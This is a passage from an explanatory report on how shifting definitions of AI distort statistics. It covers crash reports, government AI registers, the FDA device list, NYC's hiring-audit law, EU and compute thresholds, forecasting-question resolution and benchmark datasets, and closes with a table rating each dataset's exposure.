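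Part of the mismatch may come from scope, because the AIID series appears to include some crashes outside California and Tesla crashes in which a human was supposed to be supervising. Still, someone relying on AIID alone would have learned little about when collisions became more or less frequent.

The mileage reports also make it possible to calculate incidents per mile. From late 2020 to late 2024, AIID's monthly incidents stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than rising risk, explains the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant, so the rate may not have changed.

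Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles that drive themselves or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash can qualify if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so companies don't have to decide whether the system caused it.

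A manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash to NHTSA, so reports outnumber crashes. Companies whose cars send data back automatically learn about more crashes than companies that rely on customer complaints. NHTSA doesn't collect the miles driven with each system, so its counts can't show which system is safest.

In June 2025 NHTSA raised its thresholds for reporting crashes. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if the only reason to report it was that a vehicle was towed. They have to report minor crashes of self-driving vehicles only if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, whereas previously any damage was enough. Suppose companies had been reporting 100 Level 2 crashes a month, 30 of them only because of towing. The monthly total would fall to 70 even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

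This break is easier to correct for than most. NHTSA publishes individual reports that record injuries, airbags and towing, so an analyst can apply the new Level 2 threshold to old crashes and compare the same kind of crash throughout. The $1,000 threshold is harder to apply to old crashes because companies had no reason to estimate the cost of damage when any amount triggered a report.

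## Which government registers depend on someone deciding that a system is AI?

Before software is entered in a government register of AI, someone has to decide that it is AI and, in most registers, how much it influences decisions about people. A crash report, by contrast, follows an event that a company can hardly overlook.

| Register | Who decides | What they decide | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
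| US federal AI inventories | The agency that uses the system | Whether it is AI, whether it is exempt research, whether it is "high-impact" | 3,611 uses for 2025 |
| List of AI-enabled medical devices (US) | Regulators, from text that manufacturers mostly write | Whether the text describes AI | 1,614 entries in September 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | Whether a hiring tool carries enough weight in decisions | No official total |
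| EU database of high-risk AI systems | The company that supplies the system | Whether it is AI and whether it is high-risk | None yet |

### US federal inventories

An executive order of December 2020 required US agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues the instructions and combines the agencies' lists. Each entry is a "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI, so one chatbot can account for several entries.

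Agencies apply a definition from a 2018 defence law. One of its five alternatives covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which could describe a spelling checker. OMB's technical notes narrow this by excluding software that only follows human-written rules, but its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies in doubt to "err on the side of inclusion". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that some agencies listed the statistical languages R and Stata as AI uses, while others did not.

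| Inventory | Agencies with entries | Uses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 20 | 1,241 |
| 2023 | 21 | 710 |
| 2024, version of 17 December 2024 | 37 | 1,757 |
| 2024, version of 23 January 2025 | 41 | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 |

The apparent fall after 2022 is partly due to some uses not being published. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 1,241 AI uses in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), but 353 of them were sensitive or not cleared for release.

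OMB published two versions of the 2024 inventory. The *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 1,757 entries in December, and the updated version (2025) had 2,133 five weeks later, in January. All 376 extra entries came from four agencies missing from the December version: the Justice, Transportation and Education departments and the National Credit Union Administration. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives growth of 105% for 2025, which is correct only when measured from the December version. Growth from the January version was 69%, which is the better figure because the higher one counts the Justice Department's 240 existing uses as new.

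Even the 69% is due in large part to the rules on research. In 2024 agencies could leave out research unless it influenced decisions about individuals or had an agreement to move into operation. The 2025 instructions added research that aims to build a particular AI application for the agency's own use, and NASA's total then rose from 18 to 425. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the government technology site FedScoop, reports that a NASA spokeswoman said the agency's actual use had not changed much and attributed the increase to the reporting rules. NASA had listed 390 uses in fiscal 2022, so its count fell and recovered with little connection to how much AI it used.

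Without NASA, the government-wide total grew by 51% in 2025. The Energy Department's total rose from 79 to 340, and without both agencies the government-wide total grew by 40%. Officials from both agencies told GAO that a clarified definition of research lowered their 2024 totals, so Energy's rebound probably has a similar cause, at least in part.

GAO's 2023 audit found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories. Nine agencies included 277 research uses that the rules excluded, 22% of the total. The State Department listed 15 systems that it later decided were not AI, and the Department of Homeland Security made the same kind of mistake. Four agencies entered some uses twice. In a follow-up, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO still found duplicates and empty fields, and the nine agencies it rechecked had not yet carried out its earlier recommendations. GAO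 nevertheless considered the data good enough for a general overview.

The follow-up also compares the same 11 agencies in both years, which is fairer than comparing the headline totals. Their AI uses rose 94%, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while the government-wide total tripled. Much of the government-wide increase therefore came from agencies outside that group, some of them reporting for the first time.

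Auditors find wrong entries more easily than missing ones. The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no AI uses in fiscal 2022 and posted its first inventory in March 2026. In September 2026, its inspector general identified a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact but the agency's managers did not.

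Some of the most common uses of AI barely affect the total because OMB lets agencies report 20 of them collectively, including drafting documents, generating code and summarising meetings. OMB considers separate entries for ordinary commercial software "impracticable". An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may not add to the total of 3,611, even though a prototype that three scientists are testing counts as one entry.

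A rising total shows that agencies have listed more purposes for AI, not how many employees use it or how much work depends on it. About 9% of the 2025 entries covered uses that agencies had already retired, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or on trial at 1,818, about half of the entries. A total may fall because agencies have abandoned AI projects or, as NASA's fall to 18 shows, only because they read the exemption for research more strictly.

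### The FDA's list of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices for sale. Since September 2021 it has also published a list of those that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The list is meant to show developers what is already on the market.

The FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled medical devices from public documents, although its reviewers see each manufacturer's full application, which describes the software in detail. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the FDA identifies devices by the AI-related terms in the public summaries of its authorisations. *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that an earlier edition also drew on AI-specific product codes and manufacturers' own materials.

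Manufacturers write much of the text that the FDA searches. Most devices reach the US market by the "510(k)" route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company normally writes the public summary itself, but it may instead file a short statement promising to supply safety information on request, which leaves almost nothing to search. The FDA decides what goes on the list, but companies largely determine whether it can find any mention of AI.

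The first edition of the FDA's list had 343 entries, according to Citeline's *New FDA Web Page Spotlights AI/ML Progress*. The list reached 950 in 2024 and 1,614 on 4 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) compares the latest total with 1,451 "last year", which suggests annual growth of 11%. But IntuitionLabs reports that 1,451 devices had been authorised by the end of 2025, and the newest entry in the September edition dates from 29 June 2026. If so, the list gained 163 devices in about six months, or roughly 22% a year.

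The timing of updates can mislead in the same way. The FDA left the list unchanged from September 2024 until July 2025 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). A chart by the date devices were added to the list would show no growth for ten months and then a jump, although companies brought devices to market throughout. Charts by authorisation date avoid this problem.

Researchers use the list to describe about three decades of devices. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* summarises a July 2026 study that classified every device on it and found rapid growth. Some of that growth may come from changes in the words companies use, as with patents. In 2005, a company might have described its tumour-spotting software as "computer-aided detection", and a search for AI terms would miss it unless the FDA included that phrase.

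A rising total on the FDA's list shows that the agency has authorised more devices whose documents mention AI. It is weak evidence of how many hospitals use them, and a product can appear more than once if its maker gets a new version authorised. Because authorisations accumulate, a fall would more likely mean that the FDA had tightened its search or removed mistaken entries than that hospitals had given up AI. The FDA warned in a bulletin announcing 171 additions that the list was not meant to be exhaustive, and it doesn't appear to have published any audit comparing the list with the full applications.

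### Automated hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since 2023, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city keeps no central list, so any count includes only the audits that someone can find on employers' websites.

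Little in New York City's Local Law 144 depends on the word "AI". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) shows that the law covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics" or AI, so logistic regression, which caused much argument in Europe, would qualify. The difficult question is whether the tool's score, classification or recommendation "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

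If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision, an interview 45% and a CV 15%, the law doesn't apply. The same tool would need an audit if the employer cut the interview's weight to 35% and raised the CV's to 25%. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many employers have probably never written them down.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 (under 5%) and notices from 13. An employer without an audit might use no automated tool, might use one it has judged to fall outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't prove an offence.

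They also found that nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, and US employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not cover their tools. In that case, the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are overall. A later paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), likewise links the law's limited effect to employers' freedom to decide whether it applies to them.

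The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one potential violation among 32 companies, and RiskTemplate reports that the auditors found 17 among the same companies. The department struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

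If the number of posted audits tripled next year, the most likely explanation would be stricter enforcement. Automated hiring might also have spread, but the count doesn't measure that. If the number fell, employers might have stopped using the tools, or their lawyers might have advised them to give the scores less weight.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. Another law, Local Law 35, requires its agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use each year. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a 2026 state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, and that a spokesperson pointed out that the latest report contained a record number of them. The record total doesn't answer the criticism, because it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

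### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require companies to register many high-risk systems in a database before selling them. The requirement applies to systems used in areas listed in an annex to the Act, including employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It does not cover high-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, so a scanner on the FDA's list need not appear in the European database.

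The provider of a system in a listed area, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, may conclude that it is not high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions and so poses no significant risk. The Act allows this for systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for a human assessor. A program that converts CVs to a standard format would probably qualify, while one that ranks applicants would not. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

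Unlike a New York employer, a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system anyway. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would have dropped this registration duty. The final text changes the registration rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), but appears to keep a duty for these providers.

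The amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems in regulated products have until August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). So there is no meaningful total yet, and no audit.

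When totals appear, their early growth will mostly come from companies starting to comply with a new duty to register. Many older systems may never be registered, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start unless their makers change the design significantly. The public total will also leave out systems for policing, migration and border control, which are registered in a section that only authorities can read.

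Recording exempted systems could make later changes in the database easier to interpret. If it lists 1,000 high-risk systems and 200 exempted ones, and a year later lists 900 and 300, companies have probably reclassified 100 systems, which officials could check by comparing the entries. Without records of exemptions, it would look as if companies had withdrawn 100 systems from the market.

### Thresholds that count calculations

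Some rules for the largest AI models avoid these judgements by setting a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

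These thresholds come close to an operational definition, because two people with the same training records should get about the same answer. People outside the company have to estimate, usually with the formula

training compute = number of chips × each chip's maximum speed × training time × share of that speed achieved

Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full speed they would do about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 35% of full speed the total is 9.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the EU threshold, and at 45% it is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over. The total also depends on whether the company counts failed runs, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

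The number of models above a threshold is therefore an estimate. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, estimates that more than 30 models exceed the EU threshold. The count will rise as chips get cheaper and more developers can afford large training runs, even if the new models are no more dangerous than the old ones.

Better training methods can lower the count. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that first needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later and would no longer cross the threshold. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. The count could therefore fall while capabilities grow. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it, but each new threshold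 would break the statistical series, and each designation would again require judgement.

Compute thresholds also can't replace registers of sensitive uses. A bank can fit a credit scorecard on a laptop in seconds, and that scorecard may affect more people than a large model with few users.

### Should agencies and firms decide for themselves?

Agencies and firms know things about their systems that outsiders don't. Only the employer knows how much weight recruiters give a score, and in the AI-washing cases that regulators brought, the decisive evidence came from inside the companies. Self-assessment also costs less. OMB would need a large staff to inspect thousands of systems across the government, and an outside assessor would have to study each one before classifying it. The stated aim of the European amendments is to reduce the regulatory burden.

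The people who classify a federal system often have an interest in the result, because calling it high-impact brings duties such as testing, monitoring and an appeals process. The Trump administration also changed the test. In 2024 agencies had to flag any use that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, but since 2025 they have had to flag only uses whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision. The flagged share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. About a third of that fall comes from NASA's hundreds of new research entries, almost none of which are high-impact.

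Brookings tested whether agencies had used the new wording to escape the duties. Of the uses flagged in 2024 that it could match by agency and name, 85% kept the flag in 2025. The other 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Widespread evasion is therefore unlikely, though some of the uses that lost the flag matter a great deal to the people they affect.

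Honest officials also disagree about how to classify similar systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed uses as not high-impact when AI was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept the high-impact label in similar circumstances. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite answers for what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. But that question would cover many more systems, including trivial ones, and so increase the burden that self-assessment is supposed to reduce.

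Self-assessment does less harm when organisations must record their negative answers. In 2025, federal agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that the agencies judged not to be, and an auditor could check the reasoning for a sample of them. The 373 employers for whom Wright and colleagues found no audit left no such record, so an auditor would have to ask each one how it hires to find out which had wrongly excluded a tool.

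## Which datasets used for forecasting and policy are most exposed?

A change of definition can undermine a forecast as well as a trend. Forecasters use the definition in place when they make their predictions, but the outcome is measured months or years later under the definition the data collector uses by then. If the definition has changed in between, nobody can tell how much of the error is the forecaster's.

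### Forecasts inside the Census survey

Businesses that answer the Census Bureau's BTOS also say whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Later rounds of the survey can show whether these forecasts were right, but the wording changed twice in a year, so only some of them are usable.

| When businesses answered | What they were forecasting | When the result fell due | What the survey then measured | Can the forecast be scored? |
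|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to March 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | Up to September 2025 | The same | Yes |
| April to September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | October 2025 to March 2026 | AI in any business function | No |
| Mid-November 2025 to mid-April 2026 | AI in any business function | Mid-May to mid-October 2026 | The same | Yes |
| After mid-April 2026 | AI in any business function | After 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | Doubtful |

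Nobody can score the forecasts from the middle of 2025, because the rewording that November probably added more than six points by itself.

Many forecasting platforms grade forecasters with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Suppose that in August 2025 a forecaster gave a 90% chance that fewer than 15% of firms would report using AI in February 2026. If the old question had stayed in place and its trend had continued, about 12% would have reported using AI, for an excellent score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Under the new question at least 17% did, so the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible and worse than that of someone who had wrongly expected adoption to surge.

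Businesses forecast their own AI use quite well where the wording stayed the same. Goldschlag compared their expectations with actual use six months later and found that expected use began to climb faster in August 2024 and actual use at the start of 2025. Allen found that at the beginning of 2025 around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption had reached about that level by the end of June.

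The new question gave similar results at first. Bonney and colleagues report that 22% of firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. The actual rate was 19.8% in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, and a little over 21% for the second quarter, so the forecast was about one point above the quarterly rate. Forecasts from the following spring were too low. Between December and early May, no more than 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, but 24.6% were using it by early October, according to Kent Applied.

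The two questions also cover different periods. A firm that predicted it would use AI, and then used it for one project in March, was correct. But it will answer no in May, because the question about current use covers only the past two weeks.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares businesses' expected and actual AI use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than businesses expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. The new wording may explain part of the period when adoption seemed faster, since forecasts from mid-2025 look too low against figures from early 2026. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's summary of the paper, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, puts the average gap within two percentage points. A gap of that size is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but it was large in early 2024, when only one in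 twenty did.

### How forecasting questions choose a source

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, aims to make clear beforehand which outcomes count for each question. This is hard for questions about AI adoption.

One careful example is Good Judgment Open's *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate*, in which *The Economist* asked about US businesses in April 2026. The rules name Ramp's index as the source, specify which line on Ramp's chart to read, and settle the question on the figure "as first reported". This fixes the vintage (the version of a statistic published at a given date), so a later revision can't change who was right. Even a small revision could otherwise have changed the result, because most of the possible answers were bands only five points wide. The rules don't cover a change to Ramp's list of AI vendors before the April figure comes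 out.

A forecast is much harder to interpret without knowing which survey will settle it. In Metaculus' *What percentage of businesses are using AI*, ten forecasters estimated that 63.5% of businesses would use AI in five or more functions in 2029. In the 2025–26 Census supplement, 18% of firms used AI and 57% of those used it in three functions or fewer, so at most 8% of all firms used it in five or more. The share would have to rise at least eightfold on that measure to match the forecast. The forecast is far more plausible if a survey like McKinsey's settles it, since nearly nine in ten respondents to that survey already report some use.

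Metaculus' *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily* has the same difficulty. Twelve forecasters expected 71.4% in 2029. Allen gives two starting points for 2025, 12% from the Real-Time Population Survey and 8% from Gallup. In Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), three forecasters expected 75.4% of leaders to call theirs "mature" in 2029. Leaders can start using that word without changing anything in their companies. Both forecasts are weak evidence because so few people contributed to them.

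*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Manifold's prediction market *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies the panel's question. It will take its answer from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study, or from a similar study that an expert panel will choose.

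If the St. Louis Fed stops its study, experts will pick a replacement so that the question can still be settled, and their choice will partly determine the answer. Pew's estimate of how many workers used AI at work in 2025 was about half the Real-Time Population Survey's. The panel expected assisted hours to double from 4% in 2025 to 8% in 2027, so a replacement study that found half as much use could show no growth over those two years, even if the forecast was right.

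The expert panel, LEAP, uses a stricter rule for scientific publishing. It asks what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, as measured by repeating one named study. This keeps the definition fixed, although an old list of search terms may miss new kinds of AI. Other LEAP questions leave more to judgement. One is about the share of drug sales that comes from "AI-discovered drugs", so someone will have to decide how much AI must have contributed to a discovery.

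Definitions cause the most trouble in forecasting questions about incidents. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 37 forecasters gave a 58.5% chance that the government will have a list of incidents related to AI safety on 1 January 2030. The federal road safety regulator already publishes reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Someone who counts those crashes as AI safety incidents could have answered yes on the day the question opened.

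The creator's rules for the Manifold prediction market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* counted incidents involving autonomous equipment only if the equipment used machine learning and the machine learning caused the incident. This excluded ordinary computer-controlled machine tools. A trader complained that no event would ever meet the requirement of being caused "directly and unambiguously" by AI, and that the result would reveal more about the person settling the market than about AI.

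A forecasting question about a yearly incident total also needs to specify when the total will be checked, because it can change. The AI Index first reported 123 incidents for 2023, then 149 a year later. For patents, forecasters would also need to know how the count is made. Someone who took the 62,264 patents that the 2024 AI Index reported for 2022 and added 30% for growth would have predicted about 81,000 for 2023. The 2025 edition, which used a different database and different search terms, reported 122,511.

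### Forecasts that need no definition of AI

Some forecasts avoid the problem of changing definitions because they concern a named company or test. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, mostly of this kind. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September.

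Forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue can be settled from the companies' accounts, without deciding whether they are AI companies or what their customers use AI for. Anyone adding up the revenue would get the same answer, because both companies sell little besides AI. A forecast of Microsoft's AI revenue would depend on the definition of AI, since Microsoft would have to decide how much of an office subscription counts.

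Todd could therefore conclude with some confidence that most people had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The panel's forecast of work hours for 2025 was also too low, at 4% against an actual 5.7%, but that gap is small enough that a different survey could have reversed it.

Benchmarks have weaknesses too. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, compared a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first recorded the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's measured error. The correction changed one score on a known test, so anyone can redo the comparison.

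Some benchmark developers also replace their questions. LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, gets new problems over time. The median LEAP expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute will count the result as at least 33% even if later models do worse on newer problems, so forecasters know how it will treat a change in the test.

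A benchmark can also become too easy. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long software tasks take a human expert and reports the task length at which an AI model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 forecast that this length would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the model failed so few of the tasks that the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes Cotra's whole range.

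A forecast's score can also depend on how its results are combined. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that real progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted when they averaged by category of prediction, and 75% as fast when they averaged the individual predictions. Readers can check both figures because the predictions and results are listed.

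Revenue and benchmark scores are easier to determine, but they measure narrower things. A FrontierMath score doesn't show how many firms use AI, which a labour ministry may need to know, and a company's revenue doesn't show how many people use its chatbot for free.

### Epoch AI's notable models

Epoch AI also keeps a database of "notable" models, which Stanford HAI uses to compare how many each country produces. Under Epoch AI's published criteria, a model can qualify if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, has a paper with more than 1,000 citations, is historically important or has many users.

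Papers take time to collect citations, so some models qualify years after release. Epoch AI's staff also find older models they had missed. Suppose that 60 models from every year eventually qualify, and that staff add 40 in the year of release and ten in each of the next two years. At the end of 2025 the database would contain 60 models from 2023, 50 from 2024 and 40 from 2025, and a chart would show output falling by a third. Two years later the 2025 figure would also be 60.

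The citation threshold also becomes easier to reach as more people publish papers about AI. A paper of ordinary influence that would have collected 300 citations a decade ago may collect 1,000 now, so the number of notable models can rise even though the criterion stays the same. Because the database lists each model by name, users can save a dated copy and recount the models under a stricter rule.

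### Five questions for any dataset

Five questions help to judge how easily a change in what people call AI could distort a dataset:

- Who applies the AI label? People describing their own company or software are harder to keep consistent than outsiders following a written rule.
- What do they gain from it? A label that brings money or avoids legal duties will move with those incentives.
- Is the definition versioned, so that users can see which wording produced which figure?
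- Did the old and new definitions overlap when the definition changed?
- Do raw records allow somebody to recount the past under a new rule?

In the table, a dataset gets one point for an answer that suggests it is exposed, half a point for a mixed answer and none for a reassuring one. The points are rough judgements.

| Dataset | Who labels | Gain | Versioned? | Overlap? | Recount possible? | Points |
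|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment (Stanford HAI) | Companies' own descriptions, by keyword: 1 | Funding: 1 | In part: ½ | In part: ½ | No: 1 | 4 |
| US federal AI inventories | Agencies: 1 | Fewer duties: 1 | Yes: 0 | No: 1 | In part: ½ | 3½ |
| McKinsey survey | Respondents: 1 | Looking modern: ½ | Yes: 0 | No: 1 | No: 1 | 3½ |
| FDA list of AI devices | FDA, from manufacturers' text: ½ | Sales: ½ | No: 1 | No: 1 | In part: ½ | 3½ |
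| BTOS | Respondents: 1 | Little: 0 | Yes: 0 | No: 1 | No: 1 | 3 |
| Eurostat survey | Respondents: 1 | Little: 0 | Yes: 0 | In part: ½ | In part: ½ | 2 |
| Ramp index | Ramp: 0 | Publicity: ½ | In part: ½ | In part: ½ | By Ramp only: ½ | 2 |
| AI Index patents | Keywords and patent codes: ½ | Little: 0 | Yes: 0 | No: 1 | Yes: 0 | 1½ |
| AIID incidents | Editors: 0 | Little: 0 | In part: ½ | No: 1 | Yes: 0 | 1½ |
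| OECD incident monitor (AIM) | Software: 0 | Little: 0 | Yes: 0 | In part: ½ | In part: ½ | 1 |
| Epoch AI notable models | Epoch AI: 0 | Little: 0 | In part: ½ | In part: ½ | Yes: 0 | 1 |

Investment totals are the most exposed because companies write the descriptions that determine whether they are labeled as AI, and they can raise more money by mentioning AI. The public data for the charts in Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026) are totals, so readers can't exclude a company whose AI label is doubtful and recalculate.

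The federal inventories, McKinsey's survey and the FDA's list are tied as the second most exposed, but the evidence of distortion is clearest for the inventories. NASA's total jumped after the rules on research changed, although the agency's work changed little. McKinsey lists its past definitions, so readers can find the breaks but can't measure them. The FDA's list would be fairly easy to improve, because the agency holds the full applications and could check its search against them.

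The BTOS ranks only fifth, although it has the largest well-documented break of any of these datasets. The Census Bureau announced the change and published both wordings, and respondents gain nothing by answering yes. However, the old answers can't be adjusted to match the new question, because firms that answered no to the old one did not report whether they used AI in accounting. Eurostat's data are easier to compare over time because its statisticians can leave out a new item and recount.

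The question about recounting arguably deserves more weight than the other four, since good records can repair most other faults. If it counted double, the same five datasets would still be the most exposed. The investment total would have 5 points, McKinsey's survey 4½, and the inventories, the FDA's list and the BTOS 4 each, while no other dataset would have more than 2½.

The score measures only how changes in people's idea of AI affect a series, so a series with a low score can still be inaccurate. AIM has one of the lowest scores in the table, but its software often records several articles about one event as separate incidents.

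### What the exposed figures are used for

Investment figures are used to compare countries. Stanford HAI's latest figures put US private investment in AI at 23 times China's, but Stanford HAI warns that private figures probably understate China's spending, because government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. An American official who looked only at private investment could therefore overestimate the US lead. The $184 billion estimate also depends on which firms were classified as AI firms.

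The federal inventories affect people more directly, because the label "high-impact" determines which systems an agency must test and monitor. A narrower reading of the label lowers the count and removes safeguards from the systems no longer covered.

Adoption figures reach economic policy through central banks and statistical agencies. Allen wrote the Federal Reserve staff note partly to inform policymakers' thinking about productivity and employment. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis drafted *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) as part of the bureau's work on the White House AI Action Plan. Highfill and Samuels advise forecasters of AI's economic effects to account for the uncertainty in businesses' expectations.

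Incident records have policy uses too, though AIID's are less exposed. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts AIID's incidents by the EU AI Act's risk levels and assesses their effects on national security.

Policymakers may also see figures without their qualifications. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's data as showing that more than half of "all businesses" were paying for AI in September 2026. The data cover only Ramp's customers, and the Census Bureau's survey found that about a quarter of businesses were using AI at around the same time.

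## What would a stable definition of AI look like in practice?

An agency that keeps the same definition of AI for ten years will miss AI technologies invented in the meantime, but if it updates the definition, it can't compare the new figures with the old ones. The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has changed its questions so often that its results can barely be compared across years. Goldschlag notes that the survey asked firms about technologies such as machine learning in 2018 and 2021, but about AI itself in 2019 and 2023.

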